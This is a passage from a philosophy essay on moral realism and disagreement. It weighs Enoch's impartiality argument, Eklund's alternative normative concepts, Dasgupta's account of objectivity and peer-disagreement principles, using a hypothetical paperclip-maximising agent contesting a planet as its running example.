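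They then describe a moral disagreement in which people need to coordinate. Two people can save a child only if they agree on a method. Either method would work, but each thinks a different one is slightly better morally, and they have failed to persuade each other. Surely they should toss a coin. This disagreement is plainly moral, yet it calls for the same solution as the one about tennis.

The other explanation is that conflicts of preference always create some pressure towards impartiality, but other considerations often hide it. Enoch has told Manne and Sobel that this is closer to his view, but they find it hard to believe. If you want more stars in the sky and I like the sky as it is, neither of us is under any pressure to become indifferent. A Syracuse lacrosse fan also has no reason to care less about beating Cornell because someone else wants Cornell to win. Enoch could answer that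 these people don't have to decide anything together, but his argument would then depend again on the need to coordinate, which he was trying to do without.

Manne and Sobel also think Enoch's comparison between factual disputes and conflicts of preference is unfair. In his factual cases, the person who stands her ground is right and has better grounds for her belief than her opponent. A fair comparison would use a conflict of preferences in which one person knows exactly what she wants, while the other is badly informed and wouldn't enjoy what he is asking for. They find it less obvious that these two should split the difference. In conversation, Enoch replied that if my belief is true then yours must be false, whereas my preference can be well informed without making yours any worse. Manne and Sobel grant this, but reply that Enoch himself stipulates that one party's belief is better justified,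 so they may stipulate the same about preferences. This objection helps neither you nor Clippy, since you are both fully informed.

### Is it just that some things matter more?

Manne and Sobel suggest instead that I may stand my ground when it is particularly important that I get my way, whatever kind of disagreement we are having. It might be important to me personally or in some more general sense. They think Enoch finds moral disagreements special because he is thinking of the important ones. To test this, they compare moral conflicts with roughly equally important conflicts of preference.

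In one pair, the friends who were choosing between tennis and a film have decided to volunteer instead. One thinks it would be morally better to help the local amateur film society, and the other favours an organisation that teaches tennis to troubled youths, also on moral grounds. They agree on all the facts and expect to enjoy both equally, so their disagreement is purely moral. It is also minor, and each sees some merit in the other's plan. Manne and Sobel think insisting on one's own plan would be just as unreasonable here as in the original case.

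The next pair is about cruelty. In Enoch's version, one person believes that there is nothing wrong with causing dogs pain. In Manne and Sobel's version, he agrees that torturing a dog is seriously wrong and has been looking forward to doing it for exactly that reason. His friend would rather play tennis, and both want to spend the afternoon together. They have no moral disagreement, but the friend should obviously not agree to toss a coin. (Some philosophers deny that anyone could be motivated like this, but Enoch is not one of them.)

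In a final example, a married couple, Jack and Jill, share their evening meals and have been vegetarians, but Jack wants to start eating shrimp. Jill objects in one version because she finds shrimp disgusting, and in the other because she thinks eating them is wrong. Her preference is equally strong in both. Manne and Sobel think Jill may refuse in both versions, because it is fairly important that people can veto what goes into their own mouths and much less important that they can eat whatever they like. They don't think her moral reason makes her refusal any more legitimate.

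The cruelty case is perhaps less damaging to Enoch's argument than it looks. Enoch could say that torturing a dog is wrong whether or not anyone disagrees, and that people are never obliged to do something wrong as a compromise. This would be another exception to Impartiality, but a realist could easily explain it. However, a subjectivist who thinks that torturing dogs is wrong will want to say the same thing, and Enoch would then have to show why the subjectivist can't.

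Enoch thinks importance cannot explain some cases. Suppose the only two doctors in a town are both grieving and neither wants to work. Time off matters a great deal to each of them, yet they should share the shifts. Manne and Sobel reply that the patients matter even more. If the two were hospital clowns, both might be entitled to stay at home. Enoch might add that one doctor is so spineless that he will cover every shift if the other refuses, so the patients are safe either way. Manne and Sobel would still condemn the doctor who refused, but for free-riding on a colleague's willingness to do vital work.

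Enoch has also said that we should set importance aside by comparing moral and non-moral conflicts in which the stakes are equal. Manne and Sobel find this awkward for him to say, since one of his main examples of a factual dispute involves a ticking bomb.

In his review of the book, Ralph Wedgwood gives further counterexamples, which both Mancuso and Moreso discuss. A member of an art prize committee may hold out against colleagues whose taste she has good reason to distrust, even though nothing moral is at issue. And when citizens disagree about whether to ban fox hunting, they should settle it by a democratic vote, even though their disagreement is moral. Moreso replies that if the prize has correct standards, the committee is not arguing about mere preferences, and if it has none, the members should perhaps compromise after all. As for fox hunting, the citizens who lose the vote don't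 have to give up their position. They accept the result for now and keep trying to persuade everyone else.

That is a good reply about what the losers may believe and say, but Enoch's principle is about what people may do. If opponents of fox hunting have to let the hunt go ahead after losing a vote, they have in practice accepted a procedure that might favour the side they think is wrong. A vote still differs from a coin toss, because people can try to win it with arguments.

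Enoch (2014), in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously*, replied to Manne and Sobel and other critics. Mancuso reports that he allowed that the difference between factual conflicts and conflicts of preference might survive "only in a small class of cases", but insisted that it would still need explaining. Moreso agrees with him that importance cannot explain it. Mancuso is more sceptical, arguing that the more complications Enoch has to remove to make the difference visible, the greater the risk that he is choosing his cases to fit his theory. He could then ask his opponents to explain only why some moral conflicts sometimes resemble some factual ones.

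That weakens the challenge, though Enoch is right that even one clear case would call for some explanation. The drug test comes close to being one. The two researchers need to agree on a plan, yet the one who objects to hurting dogs need not toss a coin. The importance of the dogs' suffering seems a natural explanation. But if that suffering is important only to her, and saving money is just as important to her colleague, a subjectivist has to say why her concern should prevail. Manne and Sobel accept that the caricatured subjectivist may have no good answer, since he cannot appeal to any importance beyond importance to someone. They think it remains to be seen whether more sophisticated subjectivists and expressivists can do better.

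### Fairness without objective facts

Björnsson and Francén Olinder offer one answer. They start from a claim that sounds almost tautological: if you judge an action to be right, you already believe that it gives due weight to what each person affected wants and needs. A friend who insists on tennis gives her own preference extra weight just because it is hers, so she gives the other friend's too little. But if the researcher who refuses to hurt the dogs is correct in her moral judgement, her refusal already gives due weight to her colleague's wish to save money, as well as to the dogs' pain, so she has no reason to weigh his wish again by tossing a coin.

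This explanation doesn't mention objective facts, so subjectivists and expressivists can use it. Björnsson and Francén Olinder also suggest that moral attitudes might work like this because their function is to help people cooperate. If so, we should expect these attitudes to be sensitive to harm, benefit, respect and reciprocity, and to discourage people from simply insisting on what they want. But attitudes that guide us when preferences clash could not serve that function if we treated each of them as one more preference to bargain over.

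Mancuso thinks this answers the charge that subjectivists can only declare moral attitudes special. Subjectivists can now say what makes these attitudes special, just as the second opponent of eating beef could say what makes cows special. A critic can ask why cooperation matters, but Enoch also leaves something unexplained, namely basic moral facts. Mancuso adds that the realist's explanation is less simple than it looks. Enoch wants to treat an argument about cruelty like an argument about the shortest route across town, yet he thinks that moral facts are utterly unlike facts about roads and have no causal effect on our beliefs. He therefore cannot yet assume that the same thing explains our behaviour in both arguments.

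Sepielli tries to show that standing one's ground can be the impartial solution. If two colleagues disagree about whether to have dinner at Chili's or Applebee's, only they have a stake in the outcome. But if they find a stray dog, and one wants to look for its owner while the other wants to torture it, the dog has a stake too. The colleague who wants to find the owner speaks for the dog as well as for himself, and their combined interests, the dog's being extremely strong, outweigh the torturer's weak one. This colleague can refuse to compromise because he is being impartial among all three.

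Enoch objected to a similar proposal by Stephen Finlay that, if we are impartial in this way, the torturer's wish still counts as a reason to torture the dog, even though the dog's interests outweigh it. Enoch thinks it is no reason at all. Sepielli replies that everyone can matter without every preference mattering. Many philosophers think we should give little or no weight to what they call offensive tastes, such as enjoying other people's suffering. That seems a reasonable view of the torturer, though the subjectivist has to use her own moral judgement to decide which tastes are offensive.

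Mancuso also mentions an objection by Atiq, who argues that Enoch misunderstands impartiality by treating it as a willingness to step back from one's own desires. On Atiq's account, impartiality depends on what those desires aim at. For example, a nurse in a crowded emergency room might want the sickest patient to see the doctor first. A rich man offers to donate to the hospital if he can go ahead of a poorer woman who is in more danger, and the nurse refuses. She is acting on a desire and won't compromise, but she is not being partial. She would put the man first if he were in more danger and the woman were rich, and she would still put the woman first if she disliked her.

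A subjectivist can describe the nurse in this way without believing in objective moral facts, and can add that the nurse is not thinking about her own desires. The nurse's reason for refusing is the danger to the patient, even if the danger is a reason for her only because she cares about it. Subjectivists look self-centred in Enoch's argument partly because he describes a conflict about a dog's pain as a conflict about what two people want.

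Enoch could reply that the rich man also has a desire, and ask why the nurse's should decide who sees the doctor. If she says hers is impartial, she assumes that impartial desires are better. Subjectivists can believe that, since it is a moral view like any other. But then the dispute is no longer about whether they can be impartial, but about whether they are entitled to moral views of their own. The argument with Blackburn ended with the same question.

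### Does a subjectivist owe Clippy a coin toss?

Each of the two friends would rather do what the other wants than spend the afternoon alone. But you and Clippy don't want to coordinate, because neither of you would get anything you value from the other's preferred outcome, whether that is a planet of paperclips or a civilisation. If Impartiality covers only people who have good reason to coordinate, it doesn't apply to a fight like yours, and a subjectivist can accept it and keep fighting.

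You might both do better to divide the planet than to fight a ruinous war over it. That would give each of you a reason to bargain based on your own goals. If you were much stronger than Clippy, that reason might lead you to offer it only a single moon.

We can change the case so that you and Clippy do need each other. Suppose the planet is frozen solid and will stay unusable forever unless you agree to combine your reactor with Clippy's drill. You might now sensibly toss a coin, since a 50% chance of a civilisation is better than none. But that would be equally sensible if you were a robust realist certain that the civilisation was objectively better. As with the two people trying to save a child, the need to act together favours a coin toss, whatever your metaethics.

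Enoch's preferred version of the principle, on which conflicts of preference always create some pressure towards impartiality, is a bigger problem for the subjectivist. If she accepts it, and if your desire for a civilisation is a mere preference, you have at least some reason to give way to Clippy. But this reason comes from Impartiality, a moral principle that a subjectivist is free to reject or restrict. Sepielli credits Devlin Russell with the observation that even a simple subjectivist can explain why he compromises about dinner but not about dogs. He can say that this is how he wants to behave, and you could say the same about films and planets. This may sound like a poor explanation, but Sepielli suspects that people who think so have already rejected simple subjectivism.

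Your desire is also probably not a mere preference in the sense defined above, because you think that a civilisation would be a better use of the planet and you take that judgement to support what you want. Clippy may make no moral judgements, in which case it might resemble the man who simply wants to torture a dog, and you might resemble his friend. But very little can depend on this difference, because Clippy could learn to say, and sincerely mean, that there ought to be more paperclips, without any change to either plan for the planet.

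The subjectivist's other defences work less well against Clippy than they do in a dispute between human beings:

- **Importance.** The planet is extremely important to both of you, so if personal importance is enough, you may both stand your ground. To favour you, an observer would need to show that a civilisation is important in some way that does not depend on who is asking.
- **Taking account of everyone.** You can fairly say that you considered Clippy's wants before you decided against them. But if moral attitudes exist to help people cooperate, it is not clear what they require of us when we meet an agent that has never taken part in our cooperation and doesn't want to.
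- **The third party.** The planet has no stray dog on it. The only other individuals you could speak for are the people who will live there if you win, and they will never exist if you lose.
- **Impartial desires.** You want people to flourish, whoever they are. Clippy wants paperclips, whoever makes them. If a desire is impartial whenever it ignores who benefits, you both pass. If it also has to aim at someone's welfare, only you do, and Clippy will again complain that the test uses a measure it doesn't accept.

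These defences show that you can refuse a coin toss without being selfish or inconsistent, even if subjectivism is true. They also allow Clippy to refuse one, except where they rely on the value of welfare or of the lives people would live on the planet.

A realist could use the case for a new version of Enoch's reductio, but both of its premises are weak. The argument would be that if subjectivism were true, you would have to toss a coin with Clippy, and you don't have to, so subjectivism is false. The first premise is weak because a subjectivist has several ways to avoid the coin toss, as we have seen. The second is weak because it isn't obvious that you may refuse to toss the coin. Nobody would suffer on a planet covered in paperclips, and some people, possibly including realists, may be sure that a civilisation would be better and still think that you should share an unowned planet with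 the only other agent that wants it.

If Clippy wanted to fill the planet with creatures in constant pain, far more people would agree that you need not toss a coin, because they are already convinced that such suffering is terrible. Enoch's argument would then be about as strong as it is in the case of the dogs. He could use it to press a subjectivist to explain why their conviction about suffering is more than a preference. But it could not persuade an observer with no opinion about suffering, since the observer would have no reason to accept that you may refuse to compromise.

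## What moral realism adds

A moral realist would say that an observer with no opinion about suffering has missed something. If suffering really is bad, it is bad even if he doesn't notice or care, just as it can be raining without his noticing. In the same way, one use of the empty planet may be better than another, whatever you, Clippy and the observer want.

### Ruling without bias

If realism is true, the judge described earlier may have a correct standard to apply. She is not impartial between value systems, because she rules for one side based on what it wants. But a realist denies that fairness requires her to be, just as it doesn't require a teacher to be neutral between right and wrong answers. The judge doesn't have to be human either. A visitor from a third species, who felt nothing at the sight of a city, could discover that cities were worth having and rule for you for that reason.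 Yudkowsky relied on what is right in the human sense, so he could not offer such a visitor a reason to rule for you.

Realism alone doesn't guarantee this ruling, because there might be moral truths but none that settles this conflict. For example, there might be objective facts about cruelty but none about the best use of an uninhabited planet. T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He offered this as an account of what people owe to one another, which is only one part of morality, and it may give an observer no guidance about waste when nobody is there to suffer from it.

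Even a moral truth that applies to the planet might not make one outcome better than the other. Some philosophers think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If Clippy wins, the people who would have lived on the planet never exist, so none of them is worse off. A realist who thought this view was objectively true would have to conclude that the civilisation was no better than the paperclips, except perhaps for you.

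The moral truth might also be that you and Clippy ought to pursue different aims. Ethical egoists think that each agent ought to pursue its own good. Someone could similarly hold that each agent ought to pursue its own idealised values, and that this is an objective fact that was true before anyone believed it. If so, you would be right to fight for the civilisation and Clippy would be right to fight for the paperclips. A judge who knew all this would have no more reason to back you than to back Clippy.

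To rule for you, then, the judge needs a truth that does not vary with the agent. If she also wants to say that Clippy is acting wrongly, that truth has to give Clippy a reason to act differently. On Railton's theory, where reasons come from an agent's own interests, Clippy might have no such reason. It would then be much like an earthquake, which can make the world worse without doing anything wrong. The judge could still favour you because your outcome was better. Enoch and other robust realists go further, because they think an agent can have reason to do what is right even if nothing it wants would lead it to do so.

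### If the truth favours paperclips

A judge who follows the moral facts might rule against you and in favour of Clippy. It is hard to believe that paperclips are good in themselves, but a planet of paperclips would contain none of the grief, toothache and torture that any lasting civilisation will contain. The philosopher David Benatar has argued that coming into existence is always a harm, and some utilitarians give suffering far more weight than happiness. If a theory of this kind is true, the planet of paperclips may be the better outcome. The judge would then have to award Clippy the planet, even though Clippy doesn't care about suffering and is right only by luck.

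You would be the one in the wrong, and you might have a duty to stop fighting and let Clippy get on with it. A subjectivist never has to face this, because on her view nothing outside your idealised values could show that they were mistaken. A realist can reply that anyone who claims to be right about something must accept that he could be wrong about it. (How either side could find out is a separate problem.)

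Your idealised values take account of every non-moral fact but no moral facts, so it is not obvious what you would do if you learned that the moral facts favoured paperclips over joy. If you would stop caring about joy, your concern for it seems to have been provisional. If you would carry on regardless, you were fighting for joy rather than for whatever is objectively best.

### Two moral objections to realism

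Some philosophers think it is morally objectionable to let your values depend on such facts at all. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Erdur starts from the common realist complaint that if our judgements were the ultimate source of right and wrong, genocide would be permissible as long as most people approved of it. Erdur accepts the complaint but thinks the question "What if everyone approved?" is less about imaginary worlds than about whether our disapproval is the reason genocide is wrong, and it plainly isn't.

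Erdur imagines a person who thinks that everything wrong is ultimately wrong because 2 plus 2 equals 4. We might ask him whether slavery would be fine if 2 plus 2 did not equal 4. Although that is impossible, the question is a good one because it shows that his reason has nothing to do with slavery. Erdur then asks realists the same kind of question. If no independent reality condemned genocide, would genocide be all right? Erdur answers that genocide is wrong because of the suffering, not because an independent reality condemns it. In the planet case, Erdur might compare the realist to a judge who, when asked what is so good about a civilisation, points to a statute instead of to the people.

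A realist, too, can say that the people's happiness makes the civilisation better. He adds that it would do so whether or not anyone agreed, but this isn't another merit of the civilisation. Similarly, a referee may say that a tackle was a foul because the defender tripped the striker, and that it was a foul whatever the crowd thinks, but only the trip is a reason for the free kick.

Erdur anticipates this kind of reply and answers that a claim about what wrongness is may be partly metaphysical and still have moral content, just as "A was not wrong to kill B" makes a moral claim while also stating that A killed B. Erdur admits that this doesn't rule out a morally neutral reading of realism, but notes that leading realists, including Enoch, defend their view on moral grounds. That is a fair point against anyone who calls realism neutral. However, Erdur needs to show that realists give the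 independence of moral facts as the reason why genocide is wrong, and a realist who gives the victims as the reason does not do this. Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, also rejects Erdur's general framework, but allows that people may criticise theories about the nature of morality on moral grounds.

In *Immoral Realism* (2019), Hayward makes a more personal objection to non-naturalism. Non-natural facts have no causal effects, so your experience would be the same without them. A non-naturalist must therefore allow that you could be right about every natural fact concerning your partner and your life together, and still be wrong to think your partner matters. Hayward thinks it would be a moral betrayal to see your partner as mattering only if the right non-natural facts exist.

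Realists have replied that people can accept a conditional without being ready to reason from it. Most of us believe that we would have no thoughts if we had no brains. But a woman who saw a scan of her own skull, apparently empty, would doubt the scan or give up that belief rather than conclude that she had never had a thought. Likewise, a non-naturalist who became convinced that there were no non-natural facts could give up non-naturalism and go on believing that his partner matters.

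This reply shows that a realist's love need not be cold or conditional. It also suggests that his belief in non-natural facts matters less to his loyalties than he thought, if he would back the people he loves, or the civilisation, without it. He can point out that we treat arithmetic similarly. If an expert told us that 7 times 8 was 54, we would stop trusting the expert, and nobody would infer that we don't care about truth in arithmetic.

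Golub argues in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?* (2021) that no version of the moral argument is likely to succeed, and that minimal realism is immune to it. A minimal realist, much like Simon Blackburn, treats "Cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought" as itself a moral claim, so her commitments don't depend on a separate metaphysical discovery. But if the judge adopts minimal realism, she loses her advantage over the quasi-realist. Clippy could adopt it too, and insist that paperclips would be good whatever anyone thought.

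In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, Erdur calls the two views "moral shortcuts" and recommends that we learn to stand firm in our own human convictions. This is close to what Bernard Williams said about taking the human side, and like his view, it doesn't tell an observer who isn't human which side to take.

### Moral Twin Earth

Even if realism survives these objections, there may be moral facts on both sides of the dispute. Moral Twin Earth, the case that Horgan and Timmons brought against the Cornell realists, raises this possibility.

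In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is some chemical other than H2O. When its inhabitants say "water", they are talking about that chemical. A visitor from Earth might say "Water is H2O" and a local might deny it, but they would stop arguing once they understood the chemistry, because each had been right about a different liquid. A causal theory of reference explains why their words refer to different liquids, since on such a theory a word refers, roughly, to whatever causes people to use it as they do.

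The Cornell realists give a similar account of moral words. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) describes an Earth society whose practices of praise and blame respond to whether an act maximises happiness. On the Cornell account, "right" would then refer to the property of maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, the same practices respond instead to whether an act uses somebody merely as a means. When a surgeon could kill one patient to save five, people on Earth say that it would be right and the Twins say that it would be wrong. The Cornell theory implies that both can be speaking truly. Horgan and Timmons reject the theory because the two societies plainly disagree.

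Freiman explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that the argument threatens the Cornell view and any other naturalist theory on which moral words have reasonably definite referents, including theories that tie value to people's dispositions. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think the objection is fatal to every version of naturalism it applies to, though its title suggests that the paper offers a reply.

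We judge by intuition that the two societies disagree. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk this intuition in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended the argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The intuition is probably strongest when the Twins are very like us. The experiments with pentagon-loving aliens suggest that it might be weaker for a planet of Clippies than for a planet of moralists with slightly different principles.

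A realist can also accept that the two societies are talking about different properties and deny that this threatens realism. Richard Boyd, the Cornell realist whom Horgan and Timmons had in mind, wrote that each society would still be studying something that did not depend on its theories or beliefs. Timothy Williamson makes the same point in reply to Sharon Street. According to Clarke-Doane, he asks how a lack of disagreement is supposed to show that the two groups are not both expressing mind-independent truths. This defends realism but doesn't help the judge, because if your society and Clippy's are both stating objective facts, she needs some other reason to act on yours.

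### Ought and ought*

The philosopher Matti Eklund turns this worry into a general problem for realists, including non-naturalists. Eklund uses "normative role" to mean whatever distinguishes the use of moral and practical words from that of purely descriptive words. A review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* suggests, for example, that the practical "ought" has the role of settling deliberation, and that people use it to criticise one another's choices.

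A society of Clippies could have a word, "ought*", that has the same role as "ought" but refers to a different property. They would deliberate about what they ought* to do and reproach anyone who failed to do it. It would be true that you ought to build a civilisation on the planet and also true that you ought* to cover it with paperclips, so neither society would have its facts wrong.

In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) points out that just as you can say there are excellent reasons to do what you ought to do, a society with different normative concepts can say it has excellent reasons* to do what it ought* to do. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase borrowed from Tristram McPherson. A Clippy judge that might otherwise have had to admit that its standard was incorrect can therefore say that its standard is correct* and yours isn't.

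Mere realism, as Eklund uses the term, is the view that some normative claims are objectively true. It allows for objective facts about what we ought to do and equally objective facts about what we ought* to do. Many realists also think that some actions are, as Eklund puts it, favoured from the point of view of reality. Eklund calls this stronger view ardent realism. People seem to want ardent realism when they say that the universe is on their side against Clippy. An ardent realist would say that our concepts, and not the Clippies', have a special status.

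Eklund calls that status "privilege" and asks what it could be. If privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use, the Clippies will say that theirs are privileged*, because they are the ones we ought* to use. If privilege is a descriptive property, such as being simple or fundamental in physics, it isn't clear why it should matter. Learning that one concept is simpler wouldn't tell you which one should guide your choice about the planet. An ardent realist could insist that privilege exists but that nobody can say what it is. Eklund thinks this is rather desperate, since presumably nobody can think a fact that nobody can state.

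Eklund suggests that once we have the facts about what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, there may be no further question to answer. A realist who agrees can still state an objective fact when he calls the civilisation better, but he has to grant that a Clippy who calls the paperclips better* is also stating one.

### Could both words mean the same thing?

An ardent realist would prefer to show that the society of Clippies is impossible as described. If "ought" and "ought*" had to refer to the same property, at most one society could be right about the planet.

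One argument for this uses what philosophers call reference magnetism. David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. Being an electron is more natural than being either an electron or a teapot. On this view, words tend to refer to natural properties, as if drawn to them by magnets, even when people use the words a little erratically. If rightness is natural enough, "right" might refer to it in every society that uses the word to guide action. The Clippies would then be making false claims about rightness instead of true claims about something else. Mark van Roojen defended a reply of this kind to Moral Twin Earth in 2006.

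Eklund doubts that naturalness matters in the right way, and imagines two societies that use "tasty" for different foods. If one society happens to like food that contains a particular chemical element, its word picks out the more natural property, but nobody would conclude that this society has better taste. Clarke-Doane adds that even an expert who knew exactly what every word referred to could only tell us which property we had been talking about, and could not decide for us whether to kill one person to save five.

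Another possible argument is that any word people use to settle what to do must, because of that normative role, refer to the same property. This appeals to some expressivists, who think that moral words get their meaning from their practical role. Eklund is not convinced, because it is hard to see how a word's role in guiding action could fix which actions it applies to. Hare's theory is an exception, since he tried to derive utilitarianism from the role of moral judgements. But the more exactly a philosopher describes the role, the easier it is to imagine a society whose words have a slightly different one.

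Clippy may be such a case. It might have no word for "ought", only a word such as "clippy", which it applies to plans that produce many paperclips. It might always carry out the clippiest plan and never blame anyone. If only words with the full role of "ought" must refer to the same property, then "clippy" need not refer to that property, and Clippy can act on true beliefs about clippiness forever. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that the claim that a word's role fixes its reference does nothing to secure ardent realism, though McPherson thinks the ardent realist can answer Eklund's challenge in another way.

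In a 2022 article that Eklund discusses, Golub tries to turn the problem into an ordinary moral argument. If the other society's concepts don't compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do, we can argue on moral grounds that our claims are true and theirs are false, and so that reality privileges our way of using "ought". Eklund replies that we would still need to know why our claims are the true ones. Any realist could answer that this is how the world is, and answering that the role of "ought" makes them true raises the earlier doubts again.

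### Dasgupta's referee

Dasgupta's *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (2025) sets out what would break the symmetry. In football, a striker is offside, roughly, if she is nearer the goal than the second-last defender when a teammate passes to her. This depends only on where the players are standing, so the referee's judgement can be objective in one sense. But people invented the rule, and in 1866 it referred to the third-last defender. We use today's rule because we like the game it produces, and no fact about the world makes it the correct one.

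A judgement can therefore be true independently of us and still use a concept that we chose to suit ourselves. Dasgupta thinks that a fully objective judgement must be true and must also use concepts that are right because of how the world is, not because of our interests. Unlike the referee, a physicist who says that electrons have negative charge may meet this standard.

Moral realism needs a judge who discovers facts that hold for everyone, as a physicist does, rather than one who applies the rules of a particular game, as a referee does. Otherwise, when she rules that your use of the planet is better, she may be applying a real standard accurately, but the Clippies can apply a different standard just as accurately.

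Dasgupta argues that naturalness alone can't make her concepts the right ones. One example is "grue", an odd concept invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Dasgupta's version, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Geologists who described gemstones as grue could say many true things and would still seem to be using the wrong concept. Lewis would say that green is a more natural property than grue, but this makes green the right concept to use only if it is right to think in terms of natural properties. A society that loved grue could have its own concept, "gright", and could truly say that it is gright to think in terms of grue.

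To break this tie, Dasgupta defines "normative significance" as whatever fact would make one society's concepts really the right ones, if there is such a fact. It cannot consist in an ordinary property, because the other society's concepts would have a matching property and the tie would return. So it must be basic and irreducible. The grue-lovers could invent a similar-sounding term, but if normative significance exists and belongs to our concepts, their term would not give their concepts the same status.

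This is a clearer account of what an ardent realist believes than the claim that reality favours someone. But a definition can't show that anything fits it, and Dasgupta concludes that nothing is objective in the full sense, not even physics. A realist who finds that incredible can argue in reverse that if physics is fully objective, and Dasgupta is right about what this requires, then irreducible normative facts exist. That would remove a common objection to robust realism, though the judge couldn't infer from it whether those facts favour flourishing or paperclips.

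### What to do once you know

Clarke-Doane told Williamson that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. He reached that conclusion partly by comparing ethics with geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate is true of some spaces and false of others, and mathematicians don't worry whether it is true full stop. *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* describes a pluralist who treats all of mathematics this way. On this view, there are sets that obey a given axiom and set-like things that break it, and people who accept different axioms are each right about something. The pluralist is a realist because she thinks these things exist independently of us, but she denies that every mathematical dispute has one correct answer.

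An ethical pluralist could say the same about right and wrong. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) quotes a passage in which Clarke-Doane asks us to imagine that every consistent ethical theory is true of something. You ought to kill one person to save five in one sense of "ought", but not in another. A geometer who learned that her question had two answers could accept both, but you still have to either kill the one person or not. Likewise, you can believe that the planet ought to hold a civilisation and ought* to hold paperclips, but you can't use the whole planet for both.

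Clarke-Doane concludes that moral facts would not settle what to do even if there were only one set of them. If knowing that you ought to build the civilisation settled what to do, it would still settle it after you learned that you ought* to make paperclips. But once you know both, you have to decide which to go by, so knowing what you ought to do didn't settle the question even before you learned what you ought* to do.

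A realist will deny that learning about "ought*" reopens the question of what to do. A chess player who knows that her move is legal doesn't hesitate because it would be illegal in draughts. Clarke-Doane can reply that the player has already decided to play chess, whereas an observer of the planet hasn't decided which standard to follow. Other realists say that knowing what you ought to do already settles what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what they mean by "settles". If they mean that some factual relation holds between your knowledge and your decision, the Clippies' knowledge will stand in a similar relation to their decision. If they mean that you have formed an intention, then your intention closes the question, rather than a fact about what is right.

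I think the realist can accept more of this than Clarke-Doane allows.

Even a person who is certain about the moral facts still has to decide what to do, and realists never claimed otherwise. But their view does require that someone who sees that one side is right and backs the other has made a mistake. Clarke-Doane's argument doesn't rule that out, but it does mean that realists have to explain why this would be a mistake in more than our sense of the word, which is the problem that Eklund and Dasgupta raised.

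Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide. To decide whether to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you need to know that she is drowning and that you can reach her. You don't also need to check that saving her would be good, and Williams thought that a person who stopped to check such things would have "one thought too many". Similarly, an observer who cares about happy lives needs to know only that your plan would produce them and Clippy's would not. Realism matters most to an observer who doesn't care about happy lives, since a realist can tell him that he has reason to care about them.

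## When both sides are equally sure

Clippy might tell the same observer that he has reason to care about paperclips. Suppose Clippy believes that paperclips are what is really good, and is as certain of this as you are that a civilisation would be better. Suppose also that you both mean the same thing by "good", so at most one of you is right. The observer now believes that there is a moral truth but does not know who has found it.

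In most disputes he could ask which party is more reliable. If two doctors disagree about an X-ray, he can look up how often each has been right before. To do this for you and Clippy, he would need a list of moral questions to which he already had the answers. You would score well on a list that counted pleasure as good and torture as bad, and Clippy would score well on one written by other Clippies. Comparing your intelligence and knowledge would not help either, because both of you are fully informed and have reflected perfectly. You will tell him that Clippy has never felt anything and so cannot see what makes a life worth living, and Clippy will tell him that your feelings distort your judgement. Each of you is assuming something about what equips a mind to recognise value, which is part of what you disagree about.

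### Setting your own reasoning aside

Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask how sure you should remain when someone who seems as likely as you to be right disagrees with you. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Nearly everyone agrees that both should become much less confident.

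Christensen explains this with a principle called Independence. When I judge how much to trust someone's opinion in order to decide whether to change mine, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to mine. Otherwise I could argue that the answer is $43 and my friend got $45, so she must have made a mistake. A beginner could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view. On this view, if you disagree with someone you previously considered your equal, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If you were 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had checked your friend's verdicts only against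 your own. Elga thinks this is absurd.

Some disagreements are less balanced than they look. If I have checked the bill several times with a calculator and my friend still says $45, I know I am not drunk or joking, but I can't be as sure about her. Christensen counts such personal information as a reason to favor my own answer. Machuca (2024) argues that it rarely gives us such a reason in real disputes, because our information about ourselves, like our information about our opponents, is limited or inaccurate. It doesn't help at all in the dispute on the planet, because Clippy is as sober and sincere as you are.

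These arguments seem to threaten both your certainty and Clippy's. If you set aside your conviction that flourishing is good, you are left with two excellent reasoners who disagree. But Independence only tells you how to assess the other party, not what to do with the assessment. Christensen compares two rules for that. A strict rule requires you to move towards the other person's opinion unless you have independent reason to think yourself more reliable. A lenient rule requires you to move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person equally reliable.

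The rules give different results when someone disputes nearly everything you believe. Christensen imagines a man in an aluminium foil hat who believes that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside everything this man disputes, you have no beliefs left that could show you are saner than he is. The strict rule would therefore require you to doubt almost all your beliefs, so Christensen prefers the lenient one.

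### When no neutral ground is left

*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) applies the lenient rule to ethics. Suppose you disagree about abortion with three people. Ann shares all your other moral views, Beth disagrees with you about many moral questions, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about all of them. Ann's dissent should trouble you most, because your agreement on everything else suggests that she is a good judge. Clarisse's should trouble you least. You could not check her reliability on any moral question without assuming that you are right, so you have no reason to count her as your peer.

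Elga argues differently for a similar conclusion about less extreme cases. Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, so she can still judge Beth less reliable because of Beth's answers to related questions, such as whether human beings have souls. This argument would not work against an opponent who insisted on setting those questions aside too, whereas Vavova's gets stronger as the disagreement gets deeper.

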